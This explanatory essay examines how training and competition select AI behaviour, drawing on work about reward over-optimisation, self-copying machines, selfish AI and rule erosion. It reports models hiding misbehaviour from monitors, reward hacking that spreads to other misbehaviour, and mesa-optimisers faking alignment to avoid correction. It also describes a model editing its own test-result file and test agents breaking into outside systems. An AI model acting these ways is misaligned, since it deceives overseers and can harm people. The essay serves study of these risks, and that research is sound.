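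Suppose an error in copying the software creates a machine that makes 1.1 copies of itself before it makes goods. If machines are opaque, buyers pay the same price for it and give it the same amount of electricity as any other machine, so the number of its descendants grows by 10 per cent a round while the others only replace themselves. Ely and Szentes prove that the efficient economy is therefore unstable. In the only stable outcome, machines make only machines. No variant can spread there, because every machine already puts all its output into copying itself.

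If buyers can read the software perfectly, the efficient economy can be stable. Buyers can refuse to pay for machines that copy themselves too much, so firms have no reason to power the machines that produce them. But transparency only helps if prices depend on what the software does, because if every kind of machine sold for the same price, the excessive copiers would still spread.

The model omits much that would restrain such machines. Its supply of electricity is fixed, so people keep powering the machines even when they get nothing in return. People also have no way to build a machine with software they trust. Marginal Revolution's *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* suggests dropping the assumption of constant returns to scale, since rising costs would make it harder for machines to keep copying themselves. It also suggests adding richer contracts between people and machines,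 and mutants that spread at the expense of other machines instead of people. A contract would still have to depend on something people can observe, so it would not remove the problem of measurement.

### Can better measures, liability or transparency repair the link?

An obvious remedy is to keep improving the measure. Developers can collect new human judgements during training and retrain the reward model. If the coefficients stay the same each time, Gao and colleagues' formula implies that *k* reward models, each used for an equal part of the distance *d*, raise the final gold score by

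β × *d* × log *k*

Each additional reward model helps less, since going from one to two helps as much as going from 10 to 20. Retraining also does not reduce the noise that α reflects. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that later work on repeated retraining also found slower over-optimisation and shrinking gains. Developers cannot yet say how much optimisation a given amount of human data will support. More data helped in Gao and colleagues' experiments, but *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that they did not identify an explicit law for this effect.

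Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, tested the effect of better measures in a simulated population of AI models. Each model had a set of beliefs, each belief had a test score and a true value, and models with better test scores left more copies. When test scores and true values were unrelated, 35 per cent of the final beliefs were deceptive, meaning that they scored well but did harm, compared with none when the two matched perfectly. Stronger selection brought the population to its final state sooner but hardly changed that state, as we would expect if the test was an imperfect proxy for true value but did not become a worse one under stronger selection.

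In another version, Eicher drew 10 per cent of the initial beliefs from a deceptive group, and by the end 32 per cent were deceptive. Eicher assumed that this group scored as well on average as the benign group, and much better than a neutral group, so an increase was likely. Deception fell significantly only when Eicher combined better evaluators, tests that adapted to the models, and mutation. This suggests that a fixed test, even a fairly good one, is not enough.

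Wang and Huang argue that measures will cover a smaller share of what needs checking as AI systems gain tools, because testers have to check combinations of tools as well as single tools. If every pair of tools can interact, testers have 55 things to check with ten tools and 5,050 with 100. Five checks per tool would cover 91 per cent of them with ten tools but only 10 per cent with 100.

They reject the reply that one overall score could cover everything, because a single number carries too little information. But a single number can create the right incentives if it rises and falls with everything that matters. If the bakery owner could pay her assistant for the total value of his work, he would divide his time equally, even though she never measured cleaning separately. For complicated work, though, finding such a score may be as hard as judging the work itself.

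Liability makes harm costly to whoever causes it. If the dirty bakery saves 20p on each loaf but causes an average of 50p worth of illness, it loses its advantage once courts make it pay for more than 40 per cent of the harm. El and Zou note that some of their models' sales claims could be unlawful under the US ban on deceptive trade practices. But their training included no legal penalty, so it doesn't show whether the threat of one would have kept the pitches honest.

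Pilgrim and colleagues' fines are closer to a test because they acted like liability with perfect enforcement. Under these fines, accuracy rose to 94 per cent. Weaker enforcement could have removed most of the effect. At the start, an average agent got 63 per cent of its answers wrong and paid 315 units a round in fines, against an income of 100. If the market had fined fewer than about a third of the errors, the average agent would have made a profit, so bankruptcies would have been much rarer and selection for accuracy much weaker.

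Ely and Szentes's main theorem is that imperfect transparency does not save the efficient economy, however precise it is. In this part of the model, buyers see how many copies a machine made, plus a random error. They can destroy the new machines if the figure is too high to be an honest error. The descendants of a machine that makes *h* copies then multiply each round by

*h* × chance of passing inspection

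Small deviations can spread even when large ones die out. Suppose errors can be as large as 0.1 in either direction, with larger errors steadily less likely. A machine that makes 1.01 copies passes 99.5 per cent of the time, so the number of its descendants grows by about 0.5 per cent a round. One that makes 1.05 copies passes only 87.5 per cent of the time, and its descendants die out.

The proof depends on the largest errors being very rare. If all errors up to 0.1 were equally likely, the machine with 1.01 copies would fail inspection 5 per cent of the time, and the number of its descendants would fall by 4 per cent a round.

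Precision also matters more than the theorem implies, because it determines how long the takeover takes. The fastest-growing deviation doubles in about 140 rounds when errors are up to 0.1, but in about 14,000 when errors of the same kind are a tenth as large, which gives people far longer to notice. Buyers could notice sooner if they kept records. In the model, they judge each machine by a single measurement. If they could trace its ancestors and average 100 measurements, the typical error would fall from about 0.04 to 0.004, and they would usually notice an excess of 0.01.

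## When a designer chooses the training

People in Ely and Szentes's economy could not change the software of the machines they depended on, but AI developers can. They choose the tasks, the data and the criterion, and they can test a model before releasing it and start again if they dislike the result. With Alchian's bakeries, by contrast, nobody chose profit as the test of survival or could stop the competition to inspect the survivors.

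We might therefore expect directed training to serve its designers' purposes better than a market serves its customers. People disagree about how much better, and much of the disagreement is about which biological process training resembles.

### Evolution or selective breeding

In "You Don't Get What You Train For", a chapter of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare training with natural selection. Evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, yet it produced people who use contraception. People want things that used to lead to descendants, such as sex, even when the link is broken. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that training will likewise leave an AI model with whatever wants produced high scores, and that those wants may lead to quite different results once the model has new options.

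Critics reply that training is closer to selective breeding, because a breeder, like a designer, chooses the surroundings in which animals have to succeed. Dog breeders kept the animals that behaved well around people. They weren't trying to breed dogs that would leave as many descendants as possible in any surroundings. Dogs now have smaller adrenal glands than wolves and lower resting levels of the stress hormone cortisol, and seeing a human face raises their oxytocin, a hormone involved in bonding. Many breeds hardly ever attack people unprovoked, and the exceptions are mostly breeds that people selected for aggression.

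Gradient descent also has advantages over selective breeding. It does not depend on useful mutations arising, and it works on a system that can represent ideas. A dog's genome contains nothing like the idea of a good companion, but a large language model can describe one in detail, so training can connect the idea to the model's behaviour. Training may not make that connection, though, because a model can represent what its developers want without acting on it.

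The reply shows that training, unlike evolution, can be directed at what people want. It is a weaker answer to the point about contraception, which concerns what happens when circumstances change. Most dogs still live in the kind of surroundings that people bred them for, and none has had the power to change those surroundings. A dog with superhuman intelligence might replace its owners with people who walked it more often.

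### Breeding under competition

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, doubts that AI developers can choose as freely as breeders do. He argues that competition may make natural selection a dominant force in AI development, and that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. If both claims are right, the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish.

He bases the first claim on Lewontin's three conditions. AI agents will vary because companies adapt them to different jobs. New agents will resemble old ones because developers copy them, imitate rivals, and reuse data and designs. Some agents will spread faster because they are cheaper or more capable.

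Two companies illustrate his case for the second claim. One tells its agent never to break the law, and the other tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent can do everything the first can, and it has some extra options. Suppose the law-abiding agent completes 100 jobs a month and the other completes 105, breaking the law in each of the extra five. If each detected offence costs the company what it earns from ten jobs, the lawbreaker is ahead as long as fewer than one offence in ten is detected. Rivals will then copy it. Hendrycks therefore sees little use in separating artificial selection from natural selection, because competition constrains the choices developers make.

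His conclusion depends on an unusually broad definition of "selfish", which covers any agent whose behaviour spreads its own information at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to. An agent can meet this definition by doing a job so cheaply that it replaces a person. Selection may well favour agents like that, but it would take much more argument to show that it favours agents that deceive people and seize power. Hendrycks says in an appendix that selfishness need not involve power-seeking or self-preservation, because both can reduce fitness.

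Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but argue that the conditions are too weak to show that AI will become selfish. We should expect selfishness from blind selection, where nobody chooses which variants reproduce. Dog breeding meets the same three conditions, yet breeders produced meek dogs by killing aggressive ones or stopping them from reproducing. They count a population as domesticated if people control its reproduction. AI meets this test, since GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by copying itself and competing with other models in the wild.

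Boudry and Friederich also draw on Godfrey-Smith's later work, which treats populations as Darwinian to varying degrees rather than as either Darwinian or not. AI development is some way from the typical biological case because engineers make large, deliberate changes, and good ideas spread between companies as well as from one version to the next. They think the most important difference is that people with some foresight do the selecting.

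Boudry and Friederich do not claim that domesticated AI is safe, since an army could breed AI systems for lethality, just as some people breed dogs to fight. They also agree with Hendrycks that selection could favour dangerous traits in AI systems that had "gone feral" by starting to copy themselves without supervision.

Boudry and Friederich point out that competition has made flying safer. Airlines that cut corners lose passengers after an accident. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed security failures at Pan Am, and the legal settlements that followed contributed to its bankruptcy. In the terms of the Price equation, safety covaries with an airline's growth because passengers, regulators and courts can all see a crash and know whose plane it was. Customers couldn't see the harm in the case of the dirty kitchen in the last section. Competition between AI developers could make AI safer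 or more dangerous, depending on which harms people can detect and trace to a developer.

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI will be harder to regulate than aviation, since it has many more uses and nobody understands its inner workings well. They reply that breeders have always worked without fully understanding what they bred. Potato growers knew nothing about genes, and new varieties sometimes turned out to be poisonous. The comparison is less reassuring than they suggest, because testing a potato doesn't change whether it is poisonous, while an AI agent that understands how people select may behave well only when it expects a test.

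They call this objection circular, because an agent has no reason to hide its selfishness unless it is already selfish. That dismisses the objection too quickly, because models can learn to hide misbehaviour without a desire to survive. Brennan and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Baker and others, in which researchers penalised models for misbehaviour that showed in their written reasoning. When the pressure was strong enough, the models learned to conceal the misbehaviour and carried on with it. The penalty fell only on misbehaviour the researchers could see, so it favoured hidden misbehaviour.

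### One score fits several motives

A designer can change the selection criterion, but it still applies only to a model's behaviour. As Brennan and colleagues put it, selection favours the same behaviour whatever objectives the agent started with. Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris based their 2025 behavioural selection model on this idea. In their account, a motive gains influence over a model if it leads to behaviour that causes training to strengthen that motive.

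We can follow the causes through one episode of training on a coding task:

motive → code → test results → reward → change in weights → strength of the motive

Suppose the task is to write a function that sorts invoices by date. A program runs 20 tests on the code and gives a reward of 1 if it passes them all. The model writes correct code and receives the reward, and training strengthens whatever in the model led to that code. Several things could have done so:

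- The model wants the user to have working code.
- It wants the tests to pass.
- It wants the reward.
- It wants people to deploy it, so that it can pursue some other aim later.
- It has no aim at all, only a set of useful coding habits.

Each of these motives produces the same code and earns the same reward, so the reward doesn't determine which one the model learns. That depends on other things, such as which motives the model picked up from human writing before this stage of training and which are easiest for gradient descent to build.

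The score can separate two motives only when they lead to different results. Suppose an honest approach passes the tests on 60 per cent of tasks. A cheating approach does equally well on 95 per cent of tasks, but the other 5 per cent have faulty tests that it can always fool. Its success rate is then 0.95 × 60 + 0.05 × 100, or 62 per cent. If the two approaches competed under the replicator rule, the ratio of cheating to honesty would grow by 3.3 per cent a round. Even if cheating started a hundred times rarer, it would be as common as honesty after about 140 rounds.

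If the developers then repaired the tests, cheating would lose its advantage but would not disappear. The two approaches would again earn the same score, so scoring would not restore the original balance. To reverse the change, the developers would need tests that catch cheating, so that it scores worse than honesty.

In 2019 Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced the term "mesa-optimiser" for a trained network that is itself an optimiser, meaning that it searches for actions that achieve some internal objective. Training selects for high scores, but the network's own objective could be anything that led to high scores during training. They worried most about a network that has a different objective from the one it is being trained for, knows that it is in training, and scores well so that training won't change its objective.

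In his 2022 essay "Reward is not the optimization target", Alex Turner warns against assuming that a trained system seeks reward. In his account, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. A model that has often been rewarded for good code may simply have acquired many good coding habits, each tied to particular circumstances, just as a dog trained with biscuits may still sit when there are none.

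The two arguments are compatible, since neither treats the training score as what the system wants, but they imply different behaviour when a model finds a new option. Suppose a coding model discovers that it can edit the file holding its own test results. A mesa-optimiser that wants the tests to pass will edit the file, while a bundle of coding habits will probably write the code as usual, because none of its habits involve the file. Turner's argument is about what we should assume by default, and it does not rule out a model that wants reward. If editing the file raises the score during training, training will strengthen whatever leads the model to edit it.

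Some evidence suggests that training a model on one kind of cheating can also make it misbehave in other ways. Brennan and colleagues cite a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and others, in which models that had learned to exploit coding tests during training went on to misbehave in unrelated safety tasks. A habit of fooling coding tests would not by itself cause that, so the reward plausibly also strengthened something more general, such as a readiness to ignore what people want. Researchers have tried to prevent this wider misbehaviour by telling a model during training that the exploit is allowed, a method called inoculation prompting. The exploit still receives the same reward, but the model no longer has to defy anyone to use it.

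In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test scored them. Brennan and colleagues note that the incident does not show how the agents acquired this behaviour.

### When the right loss teaches less

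A criterion can go wrong even if it matches the designer's purpose exactly. *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) examines networks that classify images, such as chest X-rays that may show pneumonia. Suppose doctors think that missing a case is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. The obvious approach is to multiply the training loss by 99 whenever the patient has pneumonia.

The alternative is to train the network with the ordinary loss, which rewards accurate probabilities, and apply the doctors' priorities afterwards. If the network gives a patient a 10 per cent chance of pneumonia, the odds are 1 to 9. Multiplying those odds by 99 gives 99 to 9, or a probability of about 92 per cent. The doctors can then treat everyone whose adjusted probability is above 50 per cent, which means everyone the network originally gave more than a 1 per cent chance.

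Both approaches would lead to the same decisions if the network learned the same things under each. But the loss determines the slope that gradient descent follows, so it affects what the network learns. Autor and colleagues describe two jobs for the network, learning to tell patients apart and choosing what to report about them. The heavier penalty gives the right incentive for choosing what to report but can weaken the incentive to learn.

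To minimise the weighted loss, a network should report 92 per cent for a patient with a 10 per cent chance of pneumonia, 99 per cent for one with a 50 per cent chance, and 99.9 per cent for one with a 90 per cent chance. These reports are all high, so the network gains relatively little by distinguishing between the patients. Suppose it starts with a group of patients who all seem to have a 50 per cent chance, then discovers a feature that splits them into two equal groups with chances of 10 and 90 per cent. Using that feature cuts the ordinary loss by 53 per cent but the weighted loss by only 31 per cent.

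Autor and colleagues tested both approaches on X-rays and on two standard collections of photographs, giving one class at a time 99 times the weight of any other. They ran each version five times. The table shows the average weighted loss, so lower figures are better.

| Class with extra weight | Weighted training | Ordinary training, adjusted later | Reduction in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 7% |
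| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 0.370 | 0.347 | 6% |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.401 | 0.383 | 4% |
| Infiltration (a shadow on the lung) | 0.214 | 0.211 | 1% |
| Cats | 0.033 | 0.024 | 27% |
| Maple trees | 0.188 | 0.159 | 15% |

The networks trained on the weighted loss did worse on that loss in every case. The effect on diagnoses was smaller, because a diagnosis changes only if the probability crosses a threshold. The weighted score for correct diagnoses rose from 0.292 to 0.309 for pneumonia but did not change for cardiomegaly or infiltration. Without the later adjustment, ordinary training did worse than weighted training.

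The result fits earlier work by Caplin, Martin and Marx, who found that changing the loss affects an algorithm's learning much as it would affect a rational person for whom learning takes effort. The result may not hold for every task. Autor and colleagues point out that the weighted loss gives the stronger incentive at extreme probabilities, so weighting could help where the early stages of learning are very easy.

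Directed training has a real advantage over competition, because a designer can teach with one criterion and make decisions with another. A bakery owner has to learn from the same profits that decide whether she survives. But the designer's approach requires an output that someone can adjust afterwards. It is easy to multiply the predicted odds of pneumonia by 99, but no comparable step would make a chatbot's essay more honest.

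### After training stops

In Alchian's wage example, the market re-sorted the firms without anyone noticing that the old arrangement had stopped working. A deployed model normally keeps the weights it had when training ended. It can respond to new information in a conversation, but how it responds still depends on those weights. Because its copies are identical, selection can't favour some over others.

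Some selection continues between models, as customers switch to a competitor or developers withdraw a version that caused trouble. But there are far fewer developers than bakeries, and a new version appears only when a developer decides to train it. The designer who chose the training therefore also has to notice when it is out of date.

Further training can correct a model, but it can also undo what earlier training achieved. Brennan and colleagues study this with the selection model behind their 80/20 result. An agent has to choose between completing its task and following a rule of conduct, such as when an assistant must decide whether to send someone a confidential document. People reward sending it in some situations and withholding it in others. The lineage that grows fastest takes each action as often as people reward it. Brennan and colleagues compare three policies by how closely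 they match those frequencies.

**The task-only policy** always completes the task, so no policy grows faster in a sandbox, a test environment where a program checks only whether the agent has finished the job. When the policy is used among people, however, every copy fails the first time they reward restraint. In Brennan and colleagues' main simulation, which had 144 equally likely situations, people rewarded restraint 61 per cent of the time, so the policy's lineage lasted 1.6 generations on average. A model can therefore have a perfect record in the sandbox and fail almost immediately in use.

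**The fixed-weight policy** balances the value of the task against the seriousness of the rule. With the weights that fit the simulation best,

chance of completing the task = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(2.98 × seriousness − 2.18 × value))

People in the simulation never want the agent to break a rule with a seriousness of 2.5. If the task has a value of 1, the agent breaks such a rule 0.5 per cent of the time. At a value of 3 it does so 29 per cent of the time, and at a value of 6 nearly always. A high enough task value can always lead the agent to break the rule. The designer could prevent this by giving the task's value no weight, but then the agent would complete the task at most half the time, even where people nearly always want it done.

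**The learned policy** keeps a count for each situation. If it starts with no preference,

chance of completing the task = (1 + times people rewarded completing it) ÷ (2 + times the situation arose)

After 100 encounters in which people always rewarded restraint, this probability is 1 in 102. The formula does not include the value of the task, so a bigger prize makes no difference. The policy does poorly at first because it starts at 50 per cent in every new situation. In the simulation, it needed about nine encounters with each situation to overtake the fixed weights. Its advantage is that it can learn a different answer for each situation. This advantage does not come from having two separate objectives, since Brennan and colleagues show that the same policy can work from a single score for each action.

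### How later training erodes good conduct

A policy learns whatever its environment rewards, so training in a sandbox can teach it to break rules. Suppose people have taught it never to send a certain kind of document, and developers then train it further in a sandbox that rewards sending such documents. Each sandbox round further reinforces breaking the rule.

| Rounds in which people rewarded restraint | Sandbox rounds until half the copies break the rule | Sandbox rounds until a first violation is more likely than not |
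|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 4 |
| 100 | 100 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 37 |

The middle column is reassuring because the agent's usual behaviour takes as much bad training to reverse as it took good training to establish. The last column is less reassuring because it grows only with the square root of the earlier training and assumes that an evaluator checks one copy per round. If the evaluator checks 100 copies per round, the 37 in the bottom row falls to 4. A company that runs thousands of copies should therefore expect to see violations long before most of them misbehave.

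How an agent weights past rounds strongly affects how long its training lasts. The learned policy gives every past round equal weight. An agent that instead moves a tenth of the way towards the latest verdict will break the rule at least half the time after seven sandbox rounds, however long people trained it beforehand. This agent also adapts faster when people change their minds. A designer therefore has to compromise between making good conduct last and letting it keep up with changing standards.

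The designer could avoid erosion by making the rule an absolute ban, but that is dangerous if the rule is mistaken. In the next table, a rule's strength is the number of imaginary rounds of rewarded restraint that the agent starts with. The middle column assumes that people never want the agent to break the rule. The last column assumes that they want it broken 5 per cent of the time, and that the whole group of 100 copies is lost if no copy breaks it on such an occasion. Both columns cover 139 encounters.

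| Starting strength of the rule | Expected violations per copy if the rule is right | Chance that the group survives if the rule is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 92% |
| 100 | 0.87 | 31% |
| 10,000 | 0.014 | 0.1% |
| Absolute ban | 0 | 0.1% |

These figures depend on the harsh assumption that copies taking the wrong action leave no successors. If an agent that wrongly refuses a task can keep some of its copies, a strict rule is much less risky. Brennan and colleagues conclude that designers should use bans for rules they are sure of and whose violation would be very harmful, and let agents learn the rest.

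### Tests on small networks

Real models do not keep counts, so Brennan and colleagues repeated the simulation with small neural networks. Each network took the value of the task and the seriousness of the rule as inputs and produced a probability of completing the task. Each trained first for 20,000 rounds in which people's judgements decided the rewards, and then for 3,000 rounds in a sandbox.

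Networks that learned to predict which action people would reward behaved much like the counting policy when they kept training on their whole history. After 21 sandbox rounds per situation, they broke the firm rules 12 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for the counting policy. Networks that trained only on the newest example broke the rules more than 97 per cent of the time after three or four rounds.

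Other networks used reinforcement learning to repeat their own actions that had earned a reward. They came to choose the more often rewarded action every time, which is best for a single copy but exposes the whole lineage to a shared failure. The network trained on its whole history never broke the firm rules in the sandbox phase, so it was the safest of all on that measure. But before the sandbox phase, Brennan and colleagues also tested these networks on tasks more valuable than any in training. None had broken a rule of seriousness 2.5 for task values up to 3, the highest in training. At a value of 6, the network trained on its whole history broke the rule 69 per cent of the time, and the one trained without it 83 per cent. The networks that predicted people's rewards did so only 8 or 9 per cent of the time.

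An evaluator who tested only the familiar range would have missed this difference. Brennan and colleagues suggest holding the rule fixed and raising the value of the task step by step to see whether violations become more common. An evaluator could run this test on a large language model without knowing anything about its motives.

Such a test is needed because the small networks are a poor guide to large models. They had two inputs and two possible actions, and the results are averages over five runs. Continuing to train on the whole history is easy with a few thousand examples but would take a great deal of computation for a large language model. Brennan and colleagues say their tests do not show that the same mechanisms operate in deployed models, and they propose an experiment on an open-weight language model to find out. Their simulations also assume that the agent always sees the correct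 verdict, and that it cannot ask for clarification before it acts or deceive the people who judge it.
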